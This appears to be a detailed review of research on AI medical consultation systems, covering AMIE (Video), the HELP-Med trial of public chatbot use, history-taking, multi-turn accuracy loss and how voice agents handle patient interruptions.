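Elsewhere the agent told a patient to "follow my finger", although it has no fingers. It misidentified where another patient was pointing on the abdomen, which affected the questions it asked next. It did not adequately screen a patient with depression for self-harm. Sometimes it reported examination findings that had never come up in the consultation, apparently because they would be expected in such a case. Shah and colleagues call this "contextual completion". It is medically dangerous, and it is also a failure of grounding, since the agent treats findings as settled when neither party has established them.

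The empathy scores call for caution because the residents knew when they were talking to a physician and worked at the same two academic centres that supplied the physicians, which may have made their ratings generous. A second resident also played ten of the scenarios, which let the researchers check whether both residents ranked the physicians, AI co-clinician and GPT-Realtime in the same order. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, agreement was 0.92 for the total checklist score but 0.44 for empathy, 0.14 for explaining clearly and −0.06 for addressing the patient's concerns. The ratings that bear most directly on how the exchange felt were among the hardest to reproduce, although some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between the residents' separate conversations.

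### How AMIE (Video) answers quickly

AI co-clinician ran its steps one after another, and in tests by Nagda and colleagues that design took more than 20 seconds to reply. Their own system, AMIE (Video), runs on Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro and is much faster because its three agents work at the same time:

1. When the patient falls silent, the Talker calls on the model for a reply.
2. To keep this fast, the Talker uses very little computing power and looks at only the last five seconds of video. It also has the full conversation so far and the latest notes from the other two agents.
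3. The Perception Agent reviews a longer stretch of sound and video in the background, and keeps a running list of anything clinically relevant.
4. The Planner Agent maintains a summary of the case, a list of possible diagnoses, a treatment plan and a set of goals, such as finding out exactly when chest pain began. New input from the patient triggers an update, but the system allows only one for every ten seconds of dialogue.
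5. The Talker replies without waiting for either of them, using whatever notes are current at that moment.

Suppose a patient coughs while saying hello and mentions two minutes later that she gets breathless on the stairs. By then the cough is outside the Talker's five-second window, but the Perception Agent has noted it, so the Talker can still ask about it.

This speed means the notes may be out of date. If a patient says something alarming just after the Planner has updated, the Talker may answer before the Planner has processed it. The Talker can still respond to the patient's words, but with less reasoning behind the response. Nagda and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping the Planner's goals broad enough that they seldom change, and by instructing the Talker to handle mismatches.

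They also tested what each agent contributes. In 500 short tests using clips of people showing or describing a sign, the full system scored 59% and the Talker alone 42%. Adding only the Perception Agent to the Talker raised the score to 58%, so the Planner made little difference to single replies. The Planner mattered more over whole conversations with simulated patients, where the full system scored 87% on the case checklists and the Talker alone 71%.

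In the short tests, the system also scored only 29% on recognising a person's emotional state and whether it matched what they were saying, a weakness that matters in sensitive conversations. Sometimes it noticed a cue but did not act on it. An LLM graded these tests, so the exact figures are less reliable than the pattern. If the pattern holds in live use, AMIE (Video) could miss that a patient who says "I'm fine" is close to tears.

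Because AMIE responds only after the patient has spoken and fallen silent, it also can't step in as soon as something goes wrong, as a doctor would if a patient started a movement incorrectly. A physician who reviewed the recordings noted that one actor moved the left knee instead of the right, and AMIE did not remark on it.

### AMIE (Video) compared with physicians

In the main study, 15 professional actors played 100 scenarios in three versions each, for a total of 300 consultations: with AMIE by video, with AMIE by text chat, and with a physician by video. The ten consulting physicians averaged 4.5 years' experience since residency, and the 20 reviewing physicians averaged 15 years. The same reviewer judged all three versions of a case, using the general scales and a 20-point checklist written for that case.

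| Measure | AMIE (Video) | AMIE (Text) | Physicians (video) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 91% | 90% | 77% |
| Checklist: history taking | 86% | 85% | 78% |
| Checklist: perception and examination | 74% | 41% | 47% |
| Checklist: clinical reasoning | 90% | 87% | 76% |
| Checklist: treatment plan | 79% | 78% | 67% |
| Checklist: communication and education | 85% | 80% | 68% |
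| Checklist: overall | 83% | 75% | 68% |
| Empathy, rated by reviewers | 82% | 79% | 71% |
| Empathy, rated by actors | 76% | 70% | 69% |

AMIE (Video) scored significantly higher than the physicians on every line except the actors' rating of empathy. Its consultations took about as long, averaging 8.9 minutes against the physicians' 9.3. When the correct diagnosis could be anywhere in the first three, the gap in diagnostic accuracy narrowed (98% against 90%) and was no longer significant.

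Examination accounts for more than a third of AMIE's overall lead of 15 points, judging by the example checklist that Nagda and colleagues published. That checklist gives examination 4 of its 20 points, and its weights reproduce the overall scores almost exactly. The physicians tended to rely on questions instead of asking patients to perform movements on camera, perhaps because they usually examine people in person.

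It is unclear how much the extra examination would help a patient, since AMIE (Text) put the correct diagnosis first in 90% of cases without being able to see anyone. Nagda and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have yet to establish whether such manoeuvres are worth patients' time and effort. AMIE also led in the other four areas, so its advantage did not come only from examining more. Communication accounts for only 2 of the 20 points, so the overall score is a poor measure of how well the two sides talked to each other.

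### Whether the physicians built better rapport

Google's researchers have described the actors' view of rapport in three ways. Nagda and colleagues write in their abstract that physicians "were preferred for rapport and partnership building", but report in their results that the difference was not significant. Palepu and Schaekermann (2026), who both also co-wrote that paper, say in the Google research blog post *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* that actors rated AMIE (Video) favourably on empathy, rapport and confidence in care compared with both the physicians and AMIE (Text).

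The actors' ratings are in the paper's appendix. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large between AMIE (Video) and the physicians if chance alone were at work, adjusted for the number of comparisons:

| Rated by actors | AMIE (Video) | Physicians | AMIE (Text) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built rapport | 81% | 82% | 66% | 0.83 |
| Built a partnership | 66% | 74% | 55% | 0.75 |
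| Showed interest in the patient as a person | 67% | 77% | 57% | 0.69 |
| Made the patient feel at ease | 84% | 82% | 76% | 0.75 |
| Empathy | 76% | 69% | 70% | 0.47 |
| Confidence in the care | 96% | 88% | 85% | 0.69 |

AMIE (Video) and the physicians scored about the same on rapport. The question was yes-or-no, so one percentage point is about one consultation in a hundred. The physicians had larger leads on partnership and interest in the person, and AMIE had larger leads on empathy and confidence, but none of these differences was significant. The abstract therefore overstates the physicians' advantage. The blog is right about the direction of the results for empathy and confidence, but wrong about rapport when the comparison is with physicians. AMIE (Video) scored 15 points higher than AMIE (Text) on rapport, but that difference was not significant either (p = 0.11).

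These results don't prove that the two were equally good at forming a relationship. The 95% confidence interval for partnership runs from 55% to 76% for AMIE and from 65% to 83% for the physicians, so the physicians could have been substantially better.

Interviews with seven of the actors support the abstract better than the ratings do. The actors described human doctors as the "gold standard" for connection, citing jokes, small talk and remembering what had come up before. They found AMIE's rhythm awkward, and its silences made some wonder whether the connection had dropped. But they also said AMIE never rushed them and was consistently empathetic, whereas some physicians seemed cold. A doctor who is warm on one call and curt on the next might get the same average rating as a system that is moderately warm every time.

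### How much depends on the physicians and the raters

In the 2025 study of typed consultations, actors preferred AMIE to physicians on 25 of 26 items. Nagda and colleagues asked their actors 26 questions from the same questionnaires, and AMIE (Video) did significantly better than the physicians only on assessing the condition and explaining it.

One likely reason is that the physicians could now speak. Another is that the actors could hear AMIE's synthetic voice, which Nagda and colleagues acknowledge sounded different from a human's. The actors in the typed study had no such clue, so an effect like the one in the label experiments could have lowered AMIE's ratings only in the newer study. The newer study also had fewer cases, so a difference was less likely to reach significance.

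The two video studies can be compared more directly, because both asked the person playing the patient four of the same PACES questions:

| Rated by the person playing the patient | AI co-clinician | Physicians in that study | AMIE (Video) | Physicians in that study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 72.5% | 92.5% | 76% | 69% |
| Checking the patient's understanding | 64% | 92.5% | 68% | 65% |
| Addressing the patient's concerns | 81% | 92.5% | 87% | 81% |
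| Maintaining the patient's welfare | 83% | 97.5% | 85% | 83% |

The AI scores are at most about six points higher in the second study. The physicians' scores are 11 to 28 points lower, which turned a clear physician lead into a tie. In the first study, residents rated senior academic physicians from their own centres, while in the second, professional actors rated less experienced physicians. The cases also differed, so it is impossible to tell how much each factor contributed. But on these four questions, the claim that AI has caught up with physicians depends more on who the physicians and raters were than on any improvement in the AI.

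In the study of AMIE (Video), neither AMIE nor the physicians were very good at checking that the patient had understood. The actors' ratings for this were among the lowest they gave to either side.

### Video compared with text chat

The same system consulted by video and by text, so the study can also show the effect of the medium. Actors rated video higher for communicating their concerns effectively (89% against 79%), feeling understood by the clinician (90% against 81%) and convenience (88% against 71%). They also felt more at ease (84% against 76%) and were more willing to see the same clinician again (91% against 74%). All five differences were significant.

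Part of the benefit of video was practical, because actors could point to where it hurt or show how far an arm would move instead of describing it. One actor estimated that a consultation took 5 to 10 minutes by video but 15 to 20 by text. Another liked hearing a tone of voice. One actor said that text felt inadequate for a serious condition such as a stroke, and that it was important to have somebody to talk to.

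Some actors preferred text for private subjects. One would have chosen it for reproductive symptoms so that nobody nearby could overhear, and another found that anonymity made psychiatric scenarios easier to discuss. These remarks come from a few people imagining the situation, but they show why a higher average rating for video does not establish which medium suits a patient who is ashamed.

### What patient actors can and cannot show

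Giving everyone the same case makes it easier to compare how AMIE and physicians question patients. In one of the study's scripts, Maria Lopez, a 38-year-old, has a dull ache in her upper stomach. The actor playing her is meant to reveal, if asked, that she has been taking ibuprofen almost every day for a painful knee. If AMIE finds this out and a physician does not, the difference is probably due to the physician's questions, because the actor was ready to tell both. The researchers also know the correct diagnosis and can test emergencies without endangering anyone.

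The script also lists possible cancer among Lopez's concerns. The actor playing her doesn't have to overcome fear to mention it and won't be hurt by a clumsy reply. A real patient may give a false answer to the right question, or mention something minor first to see how the clinician responds. Nagda and colleagues cite evidence that people describe their symptoms less well when they believe they are talking to a chatbot. An actor following a script is much less likely to do so, which could make the AI seem better than it would with real patients.

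The choice of cases adds to the problem. Nagda and colleagues left out breast, gynaecological and genital complaints because they involve sensitive parts of the actors' bodies. They also left out children, and skin conditions that actors can't imitate. These exclusions were sensible for the actors' sake, but they removed many of the complaints that patients find hardest to raise. The study did include psychiatric cases, which the 2025 typed study had excluded.

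As another compromise, the physicians had to keep their cameras off because AMIE has no face or avatar to show, though they could still see the actors. This put only the physicians at a disadvantage, since they could not use the nods and expressions that would normally show they were listening. Nagda and colleagues concede that this may have reduced the physicians' ability to build rapport and convey empathy. AMIE's rapport ratings therefore equalled those of physicians whom the actors could hear but not see.

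Shah and colleagues suspect that simulation inflates communication scores, since real patients in a clinic rated an AMIE chatbot's empathy considerably lower than actors had. Actors have also studied the case and know which details belong to it. The residents in the AI co-clinician study could follow examination instructions precisely and describe the results in medical terms. Someone consulting a chatbot at home has to work out alone which symptoms are worth mentioning, and may leave out an important one.

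## What transcripts of untrained users show, turn by turn

Bean, Payne and colleagues had people with no medical or acting training play the patient in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Each of the 1,298 UK adults read one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student getting a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They then chose a health service, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions that had led to their choice. Three groups could each chat for as long as they liked with one model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web before answering. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service (NHS) website.

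Three doctors had agreed on the right service for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition from the list. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models:

| A relevant condition was named | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
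| During the conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the user's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using the models. The models alone chose the right service 56.3% of the time on average. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was no better than the control group.

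The scoring may exaggerate the gap between the models and their users. One matching condition was enough to score as correct, so longer lists had an advantage, and users named only 1.33 conditions on average. The comparison with the control group is fairer, since people in both groups wrote their own answers. The conversations took place between August and October 2024, so the models were about two years old by late 2026.

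### Where the information was lost

Information was lost in both directions. Relevant conditions came up less often in conversation than when the models had the whole scenario, which suggests that users had left out facts the models needed. Users then omitted about half of the relevant conditions that did come up from their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Users' final lists were 38.7% correct, so they could hardly tell the good suggestions from the bad.

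Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts closely. In 16, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or in response to a question from the model. In the other nine, the user never did. One person with the gallstones scenario told Command R+ about the pain but not where it was, how bad it was or how often it came.

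The participants had just read about somebody else's symptoms, so shame and forgetfulness are unlikely to explain this. The scenarios deliberately included irrelevant details, and the participants did not know which details mattered. Doctors deal with the same problem by taking a history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

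Two conversations about a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, show how much one question can matter. Both users told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the user sent to emergency care had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. Bean and colleagues present the different advice as inconsistency between very similar messages, but GPT-4o could have asked the other user how the headache started. Even without that detail, the advice to lie down was poor, because a severe headache with a stiff neck is alarming.

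Replies sometimes became worse as the conversation went on. In two of the 30 transcripts, the model began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the user supplied more details. In two others, it focused on a single peripheral term, such as "Saudi Arabia". Some users narrowed the conversation by asking closed questions like "Could this be related to stress?" *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real health conversations with chatbots, warns that leading questions can make a model agree with the user. But users could sometimes correct the model. One person with the kidney-stone scenario noticed that Llama 3 had misread the symptoms and steered it to the correct conclusion.

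The researchers also replaced the human users with copies of GPT-4o playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did, and their scores for each scenario did not predict people's scores. Many tests of newer models rely on simulated patients, which is a reason for caution about their results.

### Coding the manner of twelve conversations

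The trial's 1,800 chatbot conversations are public as the HELP-Med dataset. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (Amelung, Bean and colleagues, 2026) examines how the chatbots treated people in 12 of the long conversations, taken from two scenarios. For each model and scenario, it includes one conversation in which the user chose the right service and one in which the user did not.

Two experts rated each conversation as negative, neutral or positive on four scales, without knowing which model it came from or how it had turned out. They adapted the scales from the IC-MD (Interactional Competencies – Medical Doctors), an instrument used in selecting medical students:

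- Sensitivity covers empathy, acceptance and whether the patient is made to feel safe.
- Structuring means organising the conversation, including asking targeted questions at the right time and giving information in a form the patient can use.
- Non-intrusiveness means respecting the patient's autonomy and involving them in decisions.
- Non-hostility means keeping one's own negative emotions in check. The raters also marked a chatbot down here if it ignored an important question or kept sending the user elsewhere.

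The chatbots were nearly always polite, and GPT-4o was rated positively for non-hostility in all four of its conversations. Structuring was the weakest area. None of the eight conversations with GPT-4o or Llama 3 was rated positively for it, and three were rated negatively. Sympathy often came at the wrong time. A chatbot might say it was sorry to hear about the first complaint, then list frightening diagnoses without acknowledging how the user might feel reading them.

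### The user who asked twice how urgent it was

In one conversation, a user describes abdominal pain so bad that they curl up. The chatbot replies that the pain and vomiting are "likely to be short-lived". The user answers that it has been going on for months and that they threw up twice last week. The chatbot then calls vomiting twice a week "a cause for concern", lists some possible causes and recommends seeing a healthcare provider.

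This second reply responds only partly to what the user has just said. It addresses the vomiting but not the pain, and it treats two episodes in one week as a regular pattern. It also reverses the earlier reassurance without acknowledging the change, which Amelung and colleagues think may have undermined the user's trust.

The user then asks how urgent it is and whether they need to be seen today. The chatbot says it couldn't find any relevant information. The user tries again, reminding the chatbot that it had called the vomiting concerning. This is a repair of the specific kind described earlier, since it points to the exact statement that led to the question. The chatbot again says that it found nothing about urgency, then explains how doctors diagnose cyclic vomiting syndrome.

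The conversation already contained enough for the chatbot to give a provisional answer, or at least to ask how bad the pain was now. The wording of the replies suggests that the system had searched for the latest message and reported an empty result. Command R+ could fail this way, but Amelung and colleagues do not name the model. If an empty search did cause the failure, a chatbot that answered without searching might have avoided it.

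A warm conversation could have gaps too. In another example, the chatbot responds to "a pain in my tummy" by asking about food and stress and suggesting they work out the cause together. The raters gave it a clearly positive score for sensitivity. But when the user says the pain is bad, lasts up to an hour and follows big meals, the chatbot suggests overeating and recommends smaller meals or a walk. It doesn't ask where the pain is or how long this has been happening. The user has to bring up seeing a GP (a family doctor).

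### How much twelve conversations can establish

These examples show that such failures happen and how they unfold, but not how common they are. The 12 conversations are less than 1% of the dataset, cover two of the ten scenarios and are unusually long. Some may be long because the chatbot failed to answer and the user had to ask again. Even if the 12 had been chosen at random, a fault that appeared in none of them could still affect about a fifth of all conversations. Four conversations per model are also too few to rank the models.

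The ratings also involved judgement. Initial agreement between the two raters was good overall (0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect) but lower for non-hostility (0.58). One rater treated a missing reply as a technical fault, while the other considered it hostile. They settled such differences by discussion. As Amelung and colleagues acknowledge, no doctors did the same task, so the study can't show whether doctors would have done better. Its participants, like patient actors, had less at stake than people who are ill.

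### Whether a chatbot should imitate a doctor

Amelung and colleagues argue that a chatbot needs the same broad qualities as a doctor but should often express them differently. Users in the transcripts did not treat the chatbots as people. They typed single words without a greeting and changed the subject without explanation, which would irritate a human listener but works well enough with a machine. Some people in earlier research found it offensive for an AI to pretend to have emotions. Amelung and colleagues would therefore prefer chatbots to gather context and put alarming information in perspective than to offer more apologies and condolences.

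The difference in role also affects safety-netting, which means telling patients what changes should make them seek help. A doctor can ask the patient to come back if the symptoms get worse, but a chatbot has to send the patient to someone else, and should do so without seeming to brush them off. Structuring may matter even more for a chatbot than for a doctor, because a doctor's patient leaves with a professional's judgement, whereas the users in the trial had to weigh up the suggestions alone.

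This argument fits the transcripts, but Amelung and colleagues did not test it. An experiment could give some users a chatbot that expresses sympathy and others one that asks better questions, then compare their decisions and how they felt. The argument gives little support for chatbots that are merely brisk. The user who asked twice about urgency needed an answer more than condolences, but a reply that recognised the worry behind the question would also have answered it better.

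### Scoring each answer in a walk-in clinic

The participants in the Oxford trial were not ill, but *A Comparative Analysis of Information Gathering by Chatbots, Questionnaires, and Humans* (Li, Tauseef and colleagues, 2025) studied 45 patients who had come to a walk-in clinic near Toronto with a new symptom. While waiting, they answered questions in a text chat, and their doctor then received a summary.

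All the patients were told they were talking to a chatbot. Thirteen had a fixed questionnaire, 16 had GPT-4, and 16 had a Wizard of Oz set-up, in which one of two licensed health professionals wrote the messages. All three versions had the same 15 questions to cover, on subjects such as symptoms, medicines, family history, and drug and alcohol use. GPT-4 and the health professionals had the same instructions and could reword, reorder, skip or add questions.

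To score the conversations, Li and colleagues used the maxims of the philosopher Paul Grice, which describe how people cooperate in conversation. They say, roughly, that a speaker should give enough information but not too much (quantity), tell the truth (quality), stay relevant (relation) and be clear (manner). The researchers turned three of these into four yes-or-no codes for each answer a patient gave:

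| Code | Maxim | Example of an answer that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Manner | Asked about medicines, the patient says, "Yes, the pill." |
| Depth | Quantity | Asked about chronic conditions, the patient says only, "Yes." |
| Informativeness | Quantity | The patient reports ear pain as the reason for the visit, then again as the symptom. |
| Relevance | Relation | Asked to rate discomfort from 1 to 10, the patient says the main concern is a lump. |

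An answer was satisfactory if it passed on all four. If it failed on any of them, the researchers checked whether a follow-up question had fixed the problem. The scores therefore measure the patient's answers directly and the interviewer's responsiveness only indirectly. Two researchers coded 730 turns this way and agreed closely (0.85).

The coding scheme leaves out the maxim of quality on the assumption that patients have little incentive to give a health professional false information. This is reasonable for an earache, but less so for alcohol or drugs. The relevance code is similarly limited, because it counts only a deficiency when a patient who is asked for a number brings up a lump instead. That patient has not answered the question, but has told the interviewer what matters most, and a good clinician would follow it up.

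### Why the hidden clinicians asked more

| | Questionnaire | GPT-4 | Hidden clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions asked | 0 | 9 | 48 |
| Unsatisfactory first answers followed up | 0 of 40 | 8 of 37 | 22 of 41 |
| Answers satisfactory in the end | 79.7% | 88.2% | 92.1% |
| Satisfactory in the end on tobacco, alcohol and drugs | 61.5% | 62.5% | 100% |

The hidden clinicians were significantly more likely than GPT-4 to follow up an unsatisfactory answer. However, the only significant difference in final success was between the clinicians and the questionnaire. The result for tobacco, alcohol and drugs is striking but is based on 16 patients in each of the two adaptive groups. The question also asked about all three subjects at once, so some poor answers may be due more to its wording than to patients' reluctance.

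GPT-4 was fairly good at following up on answers that were too short. When one patient answered a question about mental health with only "Yes", it prompted them for more detail and mentioned privacy, and the patient then named depression, anxiety and BPD. But when another patient gave the same answer, it thanked them and moved on. It was much worse with unclear answers, following up on only one out of 20, while the clinicians followed up on nine out of 15.

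Medical knowledge explains part of this. A clinician who reads "the pill" can guess that it means a contraceptive, see that the guess needs checking and ask how long the patient has been taking it. Clinicians also recognised when a patient had more than one problem. When a patient mentioned ingrown hairs, excess hair, sensitivity to noise and headaches, the clinician said they would go through them one by one. GPT-4 tended to treat several problems as one. A patient with brown patches on the face, loss of balance, body pain, depression and anxiety gave a single discomfort score of 6, and it is unclear which problem the score referred to.

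Li and colleagues also think the clinicians had a broader goal than GPT-4, which worked through the list. The clinicians tried to find out what the patient wanted to say and might not know to mention. More than half of their follow-ups (26 of 48) came after answers that were already satisfactory. For example, when one patient described back pain when standing, the clinician asked whether it also hurt at rest. GPT-4's instructions included following up vague answers, so a missing instruction can't fully explain the difference.

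A simple count of follow-up questions is therefore a poor measure of responsiveness. The share of inadequate answers that get a follow-up is a better measure because it ties each question to what came before, but it can still count tact as a failure. For example, when a patient with a swollen jaw said the family's medical conditions were "too many to list", the clinician did not ask further, perhaps sensing that the patient did not want to discuss them.

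### Losing track when facts arrive one at a time

Even if a patient eventually mentions everything, a chatbot may give a different answer than it would have given to the same facts in one message. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, using 15 models and six kinds of non-medical task, including programming, arithmetic and summarising documents. They split each task into pieces and had another LLM play a user who revealed at most one piece per turn.

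In one of their arithmetic problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but two melt every 15 minutes. The user mentions the melting last. A model that has already answered "three hours" then has to abandon that answer, because eight snowballs melt each hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. The chatbot that called months of abdominal pain short-lived had similarly given an assessment before asking how long the pain had lasted.

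The models scored 39% lower on average when the information arrived in pieces. They kept 95.1% of their original performance when the same pieces came in a single message, so the rewording was not the main cause of the drop. Their best results fell by only about 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs on the same task more than doubled, which could mean that the quality of the advice a patient gets depends heavily on luck.

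Laban and colleagues identify four causes. The models offered complete answers too early, relied too much on their earlier mistakes, paid too little attention to the middle of the conversation, and wrote long replies that introduced new assumptions. Two models that reason at length before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. When a final message from the user repeated all the facts, GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, still well below the 93.0 it scored when it had all the facts at the start. Clinicians' habit of summarising what they have heard might help in a similar way, although in this experiment the user did the summarising.

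It is uncertain how far these figures apply to patients. In the 2026 version of their paper, Laban and colleagues argue that the real losses are probably larger, because the simulated users behaved well and always provided enough information in the end. The scoring also favoured the models, which got credit for their best attempt in each conversation. Patients, however, rarely reveal facts in such small pieces. Laban and colleagues found that splitting a task into just two parts was still enough to make both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini unreliable.

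*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) also found that chatbots scored lower on later questions. It used conversations built from real patients' questions and scored each answer from 0 to 100. GPT-5 fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the second, and GPT-4o fell from 58.2 to 50.2. GPT-5 stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 17 points to about nine by the third question. Claude Haiku began at 72.3 and had lost 25 points by the third question. Patients' later questions may be harder to answer, so losing track of the conversation may not explain the whole drop.

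### Whether newer models have closed the gap

In 2026 Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onwards. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python programming tasks. Two papers from September 2026 also found that the problem persists. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, all five models did worse when information came in pieces, though the size of the drop varied widely by task. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* reports that letting models look up documents improves their answers but does not remove the loss. Both papers found that a high score on complete questions does not guarantee a reliable conversation.

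These tests measure what models do with the facts they receive. Models also need to ask for facts, and ordinary chatbots still did little of that in 2025. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 130 Americans discussed their own health questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash and with "Wayfinding AI", a version that Google had trained to ask for context. The standard model asked no questions in 90% of its first replies, compared with 4% for Wayfinding AI. Participants found Wayfinding AI more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but when they compared the two directly, they had no clear preference about which to use in future. The study excluded questions about mental health.

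A chatbot's clarifying questions don't help if users overlook them. In an earlier round of interviews, only one of ten participants directly answered the questions, which the chatbot had placed among long explanations. One participant took them for "rhetorical questions to consider". Sayres and colleagues then trained the chatbot to place its questions consistently, and moved the explanations to a separate column. Users of this version were much more likely to respond to its questions. Because the layout and the model changed together, the study can't separate their effects.

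Better questioning can also improve the diagnosis. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users who had symptoms to one of five chatbots between June 2025 and April 2026. One was Gemini 2.0 Flash with few instructions, which let the user lead. Two others worked through the standard questions of a medical history, and two chose their own questions. All four were significantly more likely than the user-led chatbot to include the right diagnosis among their top five, with accuracy 28% higher on average.

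One of the four chatbots asked its questions regardless of what the user had said, but still did better than the user-led chat. The two chatbots that followed a standard history were right 77.5% of the time, and the two that chose their own questions were right 72.1% of the time, not a significant difference. So for diagnosis, asking the usual questions seems to have mattered more than adapting them to the patient. The result is less certain than the number of participants suggests, because only 1,228 people reported a diagnosis from a health professional and the researchers had clinicians evaluate 517 of these cases. It also provides little evidence on whether people felt heard, or whether a fixed list would bring out something they were reluctant to mention.

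More recent models still have trouble with history-taking. *AIPatient Arena* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro and other models with simulated patients. The information that most models missed most often was the patient's past medical history. Their most common questioning fault was repetition, including asking questions the patient had already answered. Repeating an answered question would improve a chatbot's score on a count of questions, but it would also show the patient that the chatbot had not taken in the answer.

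The way a case is described can also change newer models' advice. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a 2026 evaluation of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, by Ramaswamy and colleagues. In more than half of the emergencies, the service recommended being seen within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. When family or friends in the case description played down the symptoms, its recommendations in borderline cases shifted significantly, mostly towards less urgent care. A doctor might respond to a relative's reassurance by asking about it.

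No one seems to have repeated the Oxford trial with human participants and the models of late 2026. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical tests but were unsure whether users would benefit. A repeat could use the same ten scenarios and add a chatbot that must ask about missing facts before giving advice. The transcripts would show whether participants mention more of the relevant facts, and the participants' final answers would show whether they make better use of the advice.

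## Spoken timing: pauses, interruptions and signals of listening

Unlike a text chatbot, a voice system must handle patients who talk over it or pause mid-thought. Researchers have mostly tested this ability in the laboratory with recorded or simulated speakers, and few of the tests involve clinical conversations. The main clinical test, from August 2026, examines what a voice agent does after a patient interrupts it.

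### Three ways of cutting in

Ellis and colleagues studied an agent that telephones patients after cataract surgery. It asks about symptoms such as redness and pain, then answers the patient's questions. Working with conversation analysts, they distinguished three types of interruption:

- **Transitional sub-unit overlap:** the agent's turn has several parts, and the patient responds after an early one as if it were the whole.
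- **Recognitional overlap:** the patient sees where the sentence is heading and answers before it gets there.
- **Competitive overlap:** the patient cuts in far from any natural stopping point, to change the subject or correct the agent.

In one real call, an agent asked whether the patient had any pain in the eye, "or is it feeling pretty comfortable", and the patient said "no" over the last two words. The patient was probably denying pain, but software that matched the "no" to the end of the question would record discomfort. In another call, the patient interrupted a question with "I didn't say" and corrected the agent. An agent that ignored this repair would have continued with the misunderstanding.

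In the experiment, LLMs simulated the patient and chose when to interrupt the tested model and where to cut off its reply. The tested model could then see only the part of its reply that came before the cutoff. Two annotators judged 72 of 74 sampled interruptions realistic. The researchers ran 1,360 trials with four models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini and Llama 3.1 8B. They built four test situations, called cells, two for gathering information and two for providing it.

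### A call in which the warning is lost

In the cells for providing information, the patient asks whether it is normal to be very sensitive to bright light. A complete answer has three points: some sensitivity is normal while the eyes adjust to the new lenses; significant pain in bright light, or a red and painful eye, needs assessment; and sunglasses help outdoors if the sensitivity is mild.

The agent starts with the reassurance. Before it reaches the warning about pain, the patient interrupts with another question, such as "Should I still have some blurriness by now?" The agent answers the new question but never returns to the warning.

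The patient has heard that light sensitivity is normal without hearing when it isn't. This could be worse than getting no answer, because the patient may think it is safe to wait if the eye becomes red and painful that evening. The LLM had the missing advice in its instructions throughout the call, so it could have returned to that advice.

All four models failed in this way in 30 out of 30 trials. Without an interruption, three of them never failed and Llama failed four times. Thirty failures in thirty trials don't prove a true failure rate of 100%, but they do set a lower limit. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, keeps every rate *p* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate. When every trial fails, this means:

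1 − *p* ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/30)

Squaring both sides and rearranging gives *p* ≥ 30/(30 + 1.96²), or about 88.6%. This limit accounts only for chance variation between repeats of one scripted situation. The rate could differ for other questions or for patients who behave differently.

### Failures in the other cells

The table gives the share of interrupted trials in which each model failed. In the first two rows, failure means the agent never properly asked whether the eye was red. In the last two, it means the agent left out at least one of the three points about light.

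| What the patient did | Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said "no" before the end of the redness question (recognitional) | 40% | 83% | 77% | 37% |
| Changed the subject during the redness question (competitive) | 0% | 23% | 50% | 30% |
| Said "okay, thanks" partway through the answer about light (transitional) | 23% | 73% | 100% | 83% |
| Changed the subject during the answer about light (competitive) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

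When the agent was asking about redness, an early "no" did more damage than a change of subject, perhaps because a "no" looks like an answer, while a new topic clearly leaves the question unanswered. When the agent was giving advice, a change of subject did more damage. The models' rankings also differed between test conditions, so Ellis and colleagues argue against giving a model a single score for handling interruptions.

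Stronger instructions that the agent must return to unfinished safety advice hardly helped. After a change of subject, three models still failed in all ten trials and Gemini failed in nine. With only ten trials, the same formula puts the lower limit of the failure rate for each of the three at 72%.

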